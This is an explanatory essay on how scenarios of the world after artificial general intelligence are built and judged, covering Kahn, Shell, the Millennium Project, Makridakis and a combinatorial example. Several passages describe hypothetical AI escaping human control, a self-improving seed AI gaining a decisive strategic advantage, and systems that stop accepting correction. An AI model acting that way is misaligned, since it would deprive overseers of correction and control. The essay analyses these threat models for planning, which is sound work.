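# Optimistic, pragmatic and catastrophic scenarios of artificial general intelligence: what they are for and how they are judged

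## Scenarios, forecasts and the assumption that AGI is achieved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. AGI would affect employment, government, science and war at the same time, and researchers and planners often explore those effects by writing scenarios. They suppose that someone has built AGI, or sometimes a more capable AI, and describe several ways the world could go from there. Many of these exercises have three futures: an optimistic one, which the writers value most; a pragmatic one, with mixed results and partial but workable remedies; and a catastrophic one, with very large or irreversible harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

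### What the words mean

"AGI" has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, uses a definition close to the wording above and lists the alternatives. Some researchers require a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Others require it to form and pursue complex goals without a human specifying the method. Others focus on effects and call AI "transformative" only if the change it causes is as large as the Industrial Revolution. A system could meet the economic definition while pursuing no goals of its own, so the choice of definition partly determines which dangers a scenario has to address. It also shifts the expected dates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the study discusses, the median date for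 machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

People also disagree about whether AGI is already here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with a software setup adapted to OpenAI's models. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the benchmark's organisers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

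Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or whole human organisations, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that AI developers usually use the word in roughly this sense. Recent US government documents use it more broadly. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new name to everything that US law already classes as AI, including systems far below human level.

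A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that someone can later score. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold under stated assumptions. A scenario set is a group of scenarios meant to be read and compared together.

The survey's date of 2047 is a forecast, giving even odds that a milestone will be reached by that year. A scenario on the same subject might describe a company that completes an AGI in 2031 and rents it out by the hour. Accountancy firms stop hiring graduates, income-tax receipts fall, and the government introduces a levy on computing power. Two of the largest AI users then move their data centres abroad, and the government has to choose between dropping the levy and negotiating a common one with its neighbours. The scenario describes consequences that the forecast leaves out, and it would be a mistake to mark it wrong because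 the company finished in 2034.

### Where scenario planning came from

The method began in military planning in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at RAND, started telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. According to *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business, the name "scenarios" came from Leo Rosten, one of the film people Kahn knew near RAND's offices in southern California.

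Kahn wanted scenarios to correct "carry-over" thinking, as he explained in a text now available as Hudson Institute's *The use of scenarios*. People who knew that the year 2000 would differ from 1965 still tended to reason as if it would not. Writing out a sequence of events forces an analyst to deal with details that are easy to skip in an abstract discussion. Kahn also used scenarios as artificial case histories where real cases were scarce, as they are for AGI. He did not offer them as predictions. When critics objected that a scenario might be divorced from reality, he replied that nobody yet knew the reality in question, and that the objection should be aimed at the particular scenario rather than the method.

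Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, brought the scenario technique into business and wanted to correct the reliance on forecasts. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today. The assumption holds for years and managers come to trust it, but it fails at turning points, when a company most needs warning. In one of his examples, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

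Shell had a similar planning system, which looked six years ahead and suited steady expansion. In the late 1960s the company's longer-range studies pointed to a shift in market power from oil buyers to sellers. Shell tried scenarios in 1971 and by 1973 had recommended them across the group. Its planners warned managers that oil could rise from about $2 a barrel to as much as $10; by 1975 the price had reached $13. The warning prepared Shell's management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing.

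*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the Shell scenarios, argues that the company also used them strategically, to respond to arguments about oil from OPEC, the producers' organisation, and from the Club of Rome, a group known for its warnings about the limits to growth. A scenario can help its sponsor argue a position as well as plan. This matters for AGI because many of the people who know most about the technology also have a stake in it.

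### What could happen and what people want to happen

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to the field, groups scenarios by the question their users want answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a specific target. The first question calls for a prediction, which Kahn would not have counted as a scenario. Exploratory scenarios answer the second question and normative scenarios the third.

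Suppose a government is worried about wages after AGI. An exploratory study would start from AGI and follow wages along several paths, welcome or unwelcome. A normative study would start from a desired outcome, such as a country in 2045 where households share widely in the income from AGI, and work backwards to the taxes and laws needed to get there. Both studies need a defence of their claims about cause and effect, but the normative study also needs an argument that its outcome is worth having, and for whom.

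One set of scenarios can mix the types. In 1987 Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American, published two scenarios for South Africa. On the "low road" whites fought to keep apartheid, and on the "high road" they accepted a multiracial society and pushed for broad economic growth. Both were possible, but Sunter clearly preferred the high road. A set can also include a prediction. In *Future of work in 2050*, Barbosa, de Lima and colleagues (2022) asked participants for three scenarios: one that took the best outcome for each event, one that took the worst, and one that took the most likely. The best and worst cases mark out a range of possibilities, while the third is close to a forecast and deserves more trust as a guide to what will happen.

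### The shared premise

Scenarios about the world after AGI all assume that AGI has been achieved. They describe how events could go in that case, and they are not evidence about whether or when AGI will come, just as a map of the streets that would flood if a dam broke doesn't show whether the dam is likely to break. Any probability that someone assigns to one of these scenarios is therefore conditional on AGI being achieved.

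Shell's early scenarios had a premise of this kind. Wack describes four that the planners presented to Shell's top management, all of which assumed that the oil-producing governments would raise their tax take at a renegotiation due in 1975. This assumption let the planners concentrate on growth, demand and rival fuels, but it also tied every scenario to 1975, and the oil crisis came in 1973.

Wack held that planners may safely treat "predetermined elements" as given. These are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, people downstream at Benares can know days in advance that the river will rise. Writers who assume AGI treat it as a predetermined element. Someone who agrees with Brockman would accept this, but anyone else would see AGI as a supposition for the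 sake of argument. That doesn't make the scenarios worse, as long as readers keep it in mind.

Debates about AGI easily stall on when it will arrive. A group that agrees to assume AGI has been achieved can instead spend its time on what a ministry or a company would then have to do. Sarma and colleagues recommend using even forecasts this way. They observe that defence planners may argue about how probable a contingency is, but don't wait for agreement before preparing a response.

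The gain depends on stating the premise precisely. In a series of exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants advised on policy after AGI, and their recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. One problem is that "AGI exists" can refer to three different moments. A system may first exist inside the company that built it, later be widely used in products and workplaces, and later still begin to affect productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old intervals may not hold for AI. Still, two sets of scenarios with the same opening sentence could begin many years apart.

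Assuming that AGI is achieved leaves out futures in which it comes late, only partially or never. Sarma and colleagues write that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or government intervention could bring on another AI "winter", a long lull in progress like those the field has had before. If stagnation lasted, they write, the useful questions would be about innovation policy and competitiveness, and they do not develop that future in detail. Progress may also stay partial, with AI exceptional in some fields and weak in others, so that there is no clear moment when AGI arrives.

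The partial case seems to me the most serious omission for anyone concerned with safety. AI that falls short of every definition of AGI could still do great harm in cybersecurity, biology or mass persuasion, so planners whose scenarios begin with the arrival of AGI may be starting too late.

### Optimists, pessimists, pragmatists and doubters

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis gave an early version of the three-way division in *The forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) revolution* (2017). He sorted the then-current views of AI into four groups.

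The optimists, led by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to bring much longer lives, almost unlimited wealth and freedom from unwanted work. The pessimists included the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared that people would hand over more and more decisions because machines made them better, until they depended on the machines and were afraid to choose for themselves. The pragmatists, among them Sam Altman and the physicist Michio Kaku, thought that people could control AI through effective regulation and the recently founded OpenAI. They wanted research to focus on extending human skill rather than replacing it and, as a last resort, proposed putting a chip in every thinking machine that could shut it down. The doubters did not believe that AI was possible. Their main proponent, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, held that formal rules could never capture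 human expertise. Makridakis found that most views at the time were negative, with fewer optimists and only a couple of pragmatists.

Makridakis called these groups scenarios, but they are really attitudes. His later article, *Forecasting the Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI), Part 2 of 4* (2018), applied the same four labels to "predictors", that is, to people. The difference matters because one team can write an optimistic, a pragmatic and a catastrophic scenario without holding any of the three attitudes. The darkest group also matches catastrophic AGI scenarios only loosely. Joy did write of humans as an endangered species, but Makridakis gives the most space to a future in which people sink to second-rate status, perhaps as the computers' pets, and he allows that it might not be a bad world. Catastrophic AGI scenarios usually go much further than that.

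A set of scenarios that assumes AGI has no place for the future expected by people who doubt that AGI will be achieved. How much opinion this excludes depends on who is asked and about what. Makridakis reports a 2016 survey in which a quarter of 80 respondents said that superintelligence would never come. In an earlier poll at a conference on AGI, one participant in 60 said that AGI would never come. At least at that time, a set that assumed superintelligence therefore probably left out more expert opinion than one that assumed only AGI.

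Those figures are at least a decade old, and some of the doubters' arguments look weaker now. One was that computers could not make creative breakthroughs, because these require breaking rules. AGI Society notes that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. By OpenAI's account, one of its internal models generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. Outside mathematicians had not yet examined it. A more modest argument, that AGI will change economies much more slowly than its builders expect, remains plausible. Scenarios that assume AGI is achieved can allow for this, because it concerns what happens afterwards.

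### Four questions for any set

A reader can ask whether each scenario in a set could happen (plausibility), how likely it is (probability), whether anything like it has happened (precedent) and whether it helps anyone decide (utility).

A scenario can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Sarma and colleagues argue that an attack like that of 11 September 2001 calls for comprehensive planning even if it seems unlikely. The story of the accountants and the levy might be likely enough but useless to a finance ministry that already has a plan for falling income tax revenue.

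## What the optimistic, pragmatic and catastrophic futures are each for

An optimistic scenario describes a goal and what has to go right for the world to reach it. A pragmatic scenario gives governments, companies and households something to plan around if AGI brings neither paradise nor ruin. A catastrophic scenario shows how a disaster could unfold, so that people can see where to intervene. Published sets of scenarios rarely use exactly these three names, but scenarios with the same purposes appear under names like "utopian synergy" and "a mixed bag".

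*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for writing optimistic scenarios. People with very different values agree that extinction or mass suffering would be a disaster, but agree much less about what would be good. Avoiding every disaster would still leave an enormous range of futures, including many poor ones. Anyone who wants a good future needs a description of it to work back to the laws and institutions it requires.

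In the story of the finance ministry, a levy on computing power drove two large firms abroad. In a pragmatic version, the neighbouring countries agree on a low common rate, some firms evade it, and the ministry recovers half of the lost revenue. Officials could start drafting for that outcome now, because it mostly requires institutions they already have.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) shows how a catastrophic scenario can set out the route to catastrophe, in this case in five steps. First, people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware. Second, it does so repeatedly, and each version is more intelligent than the last. Third, one or more superintelligences result. Fourth, they gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough of a lead to dominate the world completely. Fifth, they use that advantage in a way that causes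 a global catastrophe.

The catastrophe needs all five steps, so stopping any one of them prevents it. Developers could decline to build the seed AI, or regulators could halt the self-improvement if it went slowly enough for them to notice. After the fourth step, people can no longer control the outcome, and their safety depends on the goals that developers gave the AI beforehand. If the model is right, most of the useful work therefore has to come early.

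In *Dateline*, a catastrophic scenario by the futurist David Wood (2024), an AI looks back from 2036 on how the governance of AI failed. Wood calls the story "self-unfulfilling" and hopes its readers will act so that it never comes true.

### Work/Technology 2050

One of the largest exercises to use three scenarios of this kind is Work/Technology 2050, which the Millennium Project, an international think tank, carried out over three years. According to Erwin, in *Additional Reading*, more than 450 people from over 50 countries took part, among them futurists, AI professionals, economists, artists and engineers.

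The researchers used Real-Time Delphi studies, which are expert surveys that stay open for weeks so that participants can read each other's arguments and revise their answers. The team reviewed the literature, ran a first survey, drafted three scenarios and sent the drafts back to participants for comment. It then took the scenarios to 30 national workshops in 20 countries, where people discussed what to do about them. Four of the nine Delphi studies helped build the scenarios, and the other five dealt with actions. The workshops' suggestions led to a list of 93 actions for government, business and labour, education, science and technology, and culture and the media. International panels assessed every action and proposed another 118.

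In all three scenarios AGI arrives in the 2030s. They differ most visibly in how the world's six billion workers make a living in 2050, as The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) sets out:

| Billions of people in 2050 | A mixed bag | Political/economic turmoil | If humans were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-employed | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| In the informal economy | 1 | 2 | 1 |
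| Unemployed or in transition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The pragmatic future mixes good and bad outcomes. By the mid-2030s, AGI learns almost anything much faster than people do, and retraining schemes cannot keep up. Most countries can afford a basic income only around then, after technology has lowered the cost of living. Trade unions and some entrepreneurs push, with some success, for machines that assist workers instead of replacing them. AI characters from computer games develop their own goals and cause a few disasters before volunteer hackers contain them.

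In the turmoil scenario, governments are too gridlocked to prepare and have no income guarantee in place when unemployment soars. AI developers install few safeguards and hardly cooperate on how AGI should start out. AGI evolves beyond human control and becomes a new kind of intelligent species living in cyberspace. In 2035 a single attacker kills more than 125 million people with an engineered organism. This is a catastrophe but far short of extinction, since the workforce still numbers six billion and city governments still run the infrastructure.

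The optimistic scenario, "If Humans Were Free", goes into unusual detail about money. The US Congress fails to pass a guaranteed income in 2025 but passes one in the early 2030s, when living costs have begun to fall. Across the countries that report figures, a fifth of the new money for basic incomes comes from closing tax havens, 12 percent from value-added tax, and 11 percent from licensing and taxing robots. Six other sources make up the rest. An economist could check each of these details and say which look unrealistic.

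The same scenario covers superintelligence in a few sentences. A campaign to stop AGI research fails but pushes developers to cooperate quickly, and their AGI then creates an ASI that works well with humanity. People depend on this ASI although they "don't fully understand" it, which the narrator compares to depending on gravity or genetics. The scenario's account of what has to go right covers taxation in far more detail than controlling AI.

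An earlier draft, The Millennium Project's *Three Alternative Scenarios of Work/Technology 2050* (2016), attributes the gap between the best and worst futures to whether governments anticipated the effects of AGI. The practical lesson for governments is to study basic income and plan for unemployment before they need to. In the draft's middle scenario, the "mixed bag", bioterrorists had killed over two million people in twenty years. The published version raises the toll to at least 25 million but still calls the scenario a mixed bag, and it looks moderate mainly because the worst one is so much worse.

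The Millennium Project has since moved from scenarios about work to scenarios about governance. For its new study, 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and guidelines and five models of global governance. According to *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, five authors, including Wood, then wrote five scenarios that range from failure to success. The study came out in August 2026, and its scenarios have a horizon of 2035, fifteen years nearer than the earlier one (The Millennium Project, 2026).

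### Makridakis and Michailidis

Makridakis's four groups of 2017 were attitudes towards AI. In *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution* (2025), Makridakis and Michailidis describe four futures in which the old groups are still recognisable. The language model Grok, listed as a co-author, wrote the 2,000-word first draft and suggested many references that did not exist, which the two human authors had to find and correct.

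In "Utopian Synergy", affordable and openly shared AGI helps small businesses and poorer countries. A Kenyan farming cooperative uses it to analyse soil, raising yields by 25 percent and cutting pesticide use by 30 percent. This future depends on international cooperation, safety research and wide access to AGI. In "Regulated Progress", a global AGI Safety Council enforces transparency. AGI displaces 500 million workers, and retraining could move 70 percent of them into new roles. Small firms face 30 percent higher compliance costs.

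Regulated Progress is the pragmatic future of the set, but it would not come about by default. It needs an international regulator with real powers, and no such body exists for AGI. The Millennium Project's mixed bag began as a projection of business as usual. A planner could use the mixed bag to study what happens if governments continue as they are, and Regulated Progress to study what happens if they make a serious effort. A planner who mistook Regulated Progress for a projection of business as usual would be counting on a regulator that nobody had set up.

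In the catastrophic future, "AGI Dominance", Makridakis and Michailidis describe a superintelligent AGI that escapes human control and threatens human existence. Their detailed example, however, is a medical system that makes 10,000 wrong diagnoses a year in the United States and costs the economy $1 billion. That would be a serious product failure, but of a kind that hospitals and courts already know how to handle. Makridakis and Michailidis also mention a military AGI that escalates a conflict on its own, which is closer to the future they describe, but they don't develop the example. Because the scenario doesn't explain how a faulty product would lead to a loss of control, it cannot help anyone decide where to intervene.

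In the fourth future, "Developmental Stagnation", AGI never arrives, a possibility that sets of AGI scenarios usually leave out. The two authors give Utopian Synergy and Regulated Progress a combined probability of 70 percent, AGI Dominance 20 percent and stagnation 10 percent, and do not explain how they reached these figures. Someone who assumes AGI will arrive has to remove stagnation and rescale the other probabilities, which raises that of AGI Dominance to about 22 percent.

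### The middle future and complacency

In June 2025 *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, presented a chart that later circulated widely among investors. It shows US output per person from 1870 to 2024, with four projections to 2050. The first continues the historical growth of about 1.9 percent a year. The second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. The other two depict a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In the benign case, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and output rises steeply. In the other, machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out and output falls to zero.

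Wynne and Derr consider the line with the small boost more reasonable than the two extremes, for which they see "little empirical evidence". They labelled the extreme lines as hypothetical, but Richey still objects, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, that neither comes from a model or even a spreadsheet.

The modest line needs just as much scrutiny. Raising growth by 0.3 points for ten years leaves output per person about 3 percent above the old trend, or a few thousand dollars in 2050. That boost is the lowest in a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3.0 points. The median, 1.5 points, would leave output about 16 percent above trend. (*Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, in Moneywise, and Thornhill's *Who's right about AI* both give the boosted growth rate as 2.1 percent, although 1.9 plus 0.3 is 2.2.) The chart has no line for disappointment either. Moneywise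 reports that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank suggested one, in which AI turns out to be a "damp squib" and the investment bubble deflates.

The larger problem for anyone who assumes AGI is that the modest line is based on AI being one more technology like electricity or the computer. It could describe a world with AGI only if firms took a decade or longer to make much use of it, and Wynne and Derr do not argue for that. They also wrote more than a year before Brockman announced that AGI had arrived. Moneywise nevertheless told its readers that the boring scenario was still the most likely, and that the chart was a reason to slow down. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to bet their savings on an AI boom, but it would be complacent as preparation for AGI, because the reassurance depends on a future in which AGI hardly matters.

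A pragmatic scenario can also breed complacency by suggesting that reasonable measures will be enough. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, first under business as usual and then assuming that governments and organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective steps against them. The steps lowered the average severity of the risks by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Even so, the experts gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030. The figure was 12 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, and for weapons and cyberattacks. These percentages can't be added together, since one disaster could involve several of the risks, but they are still far too high to treat the pragmatic future as safe.

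### Catastrophe and fatalism

People typically misuse a catastrophic scenario by concluding that nothing can be done. Mironov (2026), in *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, roughly maps possible futures for people new to AI safety. In one of them, people create AGI but fail to align its goals with their own, and then "we probably all die". Mironov advises readers who expect this future and care mostly about their own lives to enjoy themselves and not save too much for retirement. Readers who care about humanity are advised to work very hard during the few years when they can still affect the outcome.

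Both pieces of advice follow from the same scenario, but the second needs a point at which the work could make a difference, and Mironov's short sketch does not include one. When a scenario consists of little more than "AGI arrives and everyone dies", a reader can easily take the ending as settled. Optimistic scenarios can cause the same passivity. Mironov observes that people who expect utopia can more or less do nothing and wait for it.

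A set of scenarios may also need more than one catastrophe, because different disasters call for different precautions. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, separates the familiar story of an AI that turns on humanity from one in which the AI does exactly what its operator asks. For example, a legitimate, government-funded laboratory might use AI to run many more experiments on dangerous pathogens and accidentally start a pandemic. Stricter laboratory rules might prevent this, but research on aligning AI would not. Borretti thinks such an accident could probably happen today.

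Some academic writing offers little help in working out how a catastrophe would unfold. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented debate with bold claims that authors often failed to support. A frightening ending tends to distract readers from weak steps in the middle of a scenario, but people need to understand those steps to prevent the catastrophe.

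### Exercises that describe only good futures

Some organisations deliberately leave out the darker scenarios. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, ran a contest for descriptions of a good world in 2045 to learn which worlds people find desirable and how to reach one. The rules, in its *Worldbuilding competition*, required a world that was not dystopian, with AGI that had existed for at least five years, a steady if uneasy balance of power between the United States, the European Union and China, and no major wars or other global catastrophes. Entrants had to supply a timeline with at least two events for every year from 2022 to 2045. They also wrote stories of a day in the life of their world and answered questions about it, according to *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) by CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose joint team won a second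 prize.

The yearly timeline was useful because it kept entrants from entirely skipping the dangerous period before a good outcome, when AI is advancing quickly, institutions lag behind and it is unclear who will hold power. *Mapping Positive Visions* finds that most optimistic accounts skip this period and describe only the outcome. But the rules also assumed much of what entrants needed to explain, including peace between the great powers, which is one of the things that would have to go right.

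The Foresight Institute, another non-profit, published two hopeful scenarios called *AI Pathways*. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them, and 13 people contributed to each through expert interviews or comments on drafts. In the "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway, progress comes from many independent groups that prioritise protective technologies. In the "Tool AI" pathway, developers build powerful systems with little autonomy and obtain many of the expected benefits of AGI from them.

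The Tool AI pathway therefore rejects the premise that most of these sets share. It is useful for discussing whether to build AGI, but not for a government that already has to deal with it. The Foresight Institute also posted milestones from both pathways as questions on the forecasting site Metaculus and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. This let outsiders challenge particular steps, which is uncommon for optimistic scenarios.

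An optimistic scenario becomes advertising when its author lists the benefits and leaves out the conditions. Many of the best-known hopeful accounts come from people who sell AI. *AGI 시대는 유토피아인가 디스토피아인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on four futures after AGI, takes one of its two utopias from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wrote in 2024 that within five to ten years powerful AI could defeat most infectious diseases and cancers and double the human lifespan. Elon Musk, quoted by Moneywise, has promised a world in which "everyone can have a penthouse if they want".

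A prediction can be true even if the person making it has a commercial interest in it, and a cure for most cancers would be wonderful. But *Mapping Positive Visions* notes that a future of cured diseases and cheap energy leaves open who governs and who holds power, and that people will still compete for goods whose value lies in having what others lack. The top floor in Musk's example is one such good, because a building has only one.

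### Who would call it optimistic?

In one possible future, everyone is rich, healthy and free to spend the day as they like, but a superintelligent AI runs the world and nobody can overrule it. "Core Central", the Cambridge team's worldbuilding entry, is a partial example. According to the podcast Imagine a World, the team made one centralised AGI the system of government for its entire world, which eventually moved beyond nation states.

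People who judge a future by how well everyone lives could call this one optimistic. So could those who hope AI will come to understand human values better than humans can express them. A liberal who thinks nobody, however wise or kind, may impose a way of life on others would object unless people had a real chance to leave. Someone who thinks humanity does not yet know what is best would object that the arrangement leaves no way to correct a mistake.

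The same disagreement affects what counts as a catastrophe. Many writers treat a permanent loss of human control as catastrophic in itself. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* instead treats the harm as depending on what the AI does after humans lose control. Two teams could therefore agree on every fact about a future world, yet one could class it as optimistic and the other as catastrophic.

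Even if developers align AI, a few people could control it. Borretti distinguishes AI that follows its operator's intentions from AI that follows an impersonal system of values. With the first kind, much depends on who the operators are and how many there are. Mironov's map divides the future with aligned AGI into utopia and a "capitalist hell", where the owners of capital no longer need anyone's labour and the poor stay poor forever. Wood returned to the subject in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), arguing that the few people who will control near-AGI systems deserve as much attention as the danger of AI escaping control.

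Those few people might well call this future optimistic, and others would agree. *Mapping Positive Visions* observes that people who worry most about extreme misuse of AI, such as a home-made plague, will tolerate more concentrated power because it keeps dangerous tools out of many hands, while those who worry most about a bad regime becoming permanent want power spread widely, even if that brings some disorder. An author who sorted futures only by whether alignment succeeded would count Mironov's hell among the good ones.

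The hardest scenario to classify is one without a disaster. People hand one decision after another to AI because it decides better than they do, and after some decades they have little influence over the economy or the state. Lee calls this "quiet disempowerment", classes it as one of two dystopias and thinks it has already begun. Mironov's map does not include it. Makridakis described something similar in 2017. He placed it among the pessimists' expectations but allowed that it might not be a bad world.

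Parts of it even appear in the Millennium Project's optimistic scenario, where AGI runs the basic infrastructure and personal AI guides people throughout the day, offering them a choice of fulfilling activities each morning. The narrator calls this freedom, but Lee could reasonably call it disempowerment, even though people are well served. The case is also hard to use for anyone who wants a catastrophic scenario to show where to intervene, because each step looks like an improvement to the person who takes it.

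People can rank futures differently even when they agree on the facts and care only about their own survival. In an example with made-up numbers, Mironov compares AGI in three years, with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, to AGI in fifteen years, with a 5 percent chance. In either case, if everyone survives, AGI has a 20 percent chance of curing all illness, including ageing, so the chance of a cure is 16 percent with early AGI and 19 percent with late AGI. A 30-year-old who will very probably live another fifteen years should prefer to wait. For a 75-year-old with, say, a one in three chance of reaching 90, waiting cuts the personal chance of a cure to about 6 percent. That person may prefer early AGI, which exposes everyone else to four times the risk of extinction.

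Calling a future "optimistic" or "catastrophic" therefore involves judgements about whose welfare counts, how much self-government is worth and what risks are acceptable. Authors can easily state those judgements next to the labels. "If Humans Were Free", for example, could say in one sentence that it accepts permanent dependence on an AI that nobody fully understands, provided that people are prosperous and choose how to spend their days. Readers who reject that judgement could still use the scenario's plan for funding a basic income.

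## How a set is built, and why it often has three members

A team can build an optimistic, a pragmatic and a catastrophic scenario by starting from the three labels and inventing a future to fit each one. Many teams instead start by listing the factors they are uncertain about. They then combine the possible outcomes in every way and turn a few of the combinations into stories. This takes longer, but it gives the team a record of the futures it left out.

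### From uncertain factors to finished stories

Planners begin by separating what they know from what they don't. *Planning for Multiple Futures*, a review in The Systems Thinker of a popular book by the scenario planner Peter Schwartz, describes how scenario builders combine forces already at work, such as population change, with less certain ones. An uncertain factor that greatly affects the outcome is called a critical uncertainty. Planners put the developments they feel sure of in the background of every scenario.

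For each critical uncertainty, the team defines two or more outcomes, usually the extremes it thinks possible. If these extremes are too moderate, the scenarios will understate how much could change. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* mentions an investment bank whose worst case in 2001 was a 5 percent fall in revenue. The downturn that followed showed this to be far too optimistic.

The team then lists the combinations, and their number grows quickly. Three factors with two outcomes each combine in eight ways, five factors in 32 and nine in 512. With three outcomes each, three factors combine in 27 ways.

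To shorten the list, teams often use morphological analysis, in which they look for pairs of outcomes that cannot occur together and remove every combination that contains such a pair. This takes much less work than checking each combination, because nine yes-or-no factors have 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of outcomes, and ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the list.

Some teams score each pair instead of only allowing or forbidding it. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of the world in 2040 with 11 factors and a total of 45 possible states, which combine in 4.05 million ways. Researchers judged how strongly the states promote or restrain one another, which takes fewer than a thousand pairings. Software then added up the judgements and found very few combinations stable enough to last. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels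 for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes using an AI model to simulate the experts who make these judgements, for scenarios about reaching net-zero emissions.

The arithmetic guarantees only that the scenarios agree with the judgements, which may be wrong. A test for stability could also mislead anyone writing about AGI, because a year in which only one company has AGI would probably be unstable, but what happens that year could determine what follows.

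Finally, the team chooses a few of the surviving combinations and writes each one as a sequence of events. This also tests the combinations, because one that looks fine in a table may have no believable route leading to it.

### An example with eight futures

Suppose that AGI has been achieved and that three things remain uncertain. Control holds if people can still correct AI systems or switch them off. Benefits are shared if most households receive a substantial income from AGI. Institutions keep pace if lawmakers, courts and regulators deal with problems about as fast as the problems appear. These are the eight combinations, with names for convenience:

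| Future | Control holds | Benefits shared | Institutions keep pace | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plenty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Households live well from AGI, and regulators fix faults as they find them. |
| Lawless plenty | Yes | Yes | No | Households live well, but courts cannot say who is liable when an AI surgeon kills a patient. |
| Orderly inequality | Yes | No | Yes | Regulators are competent and markets run smoothly, while a few owners collect most of the income. |
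| Unchecked owners | Yes | No | No | A few owners command obedient AGI, and no court or parliament can restrain them. |
| Guided comfort | No | Yes | Yes | AI systems no longer accept correction but keep people prosperous, and governments adapt the law to this. |
| Quiet drift | No | Yes | No | Living standards rise while people gradually lose their say over the economy and the state. |
| Containment | No | No | Yes | Uncontrolled systems do serious damage, and governments act fast enough to keep it local. |
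| Breakdown | No | No | No | Uncontrolled systems do serious damage, and nobody organises a response. |

A team that wanted a good, a middling and a bad future might choose Steady plenty, Orderly inequality and Breakdown. Each is a reasonable choice, but together they leave out five other futures. The previous section described two of these as serious dangers. They are Unchecked owners, which is the world of Wood's oligarchs, and Quiet drift, which is close to what Lee calls quiet disempowerment.

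The trio also makes it hard to see how the factors relate to each other. In its three futures, institutions keep pace when control holds and fail when it is lost. A minister may believe that good regulators could limit the harm from AI that had escaped control. The trio cannot be used to examine that belief, because regulators fail in its only future where AI escapes control.

Whether the missing futures are coherent depends on what "keeping pace" means. If it includes enforcing the law against AI systems, then Guided comfort and Containment are contradictory, because institutions cannot be keeping pace while AI systems ignore them, and the list shrinks to six. If it only means passing suitable laws and organising emergency responses quickly, both can stay. A team therefore has to settle its definitions before it removes any futures, and keep to them afterwards.

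### The British set: from 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, built its first AI scenarios in 2023, looking ahead to 2030. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) reports that the project identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Every scenario also included developments that the project treated as nearly certain, such as the most advanced models continuing to improve over the next few years.

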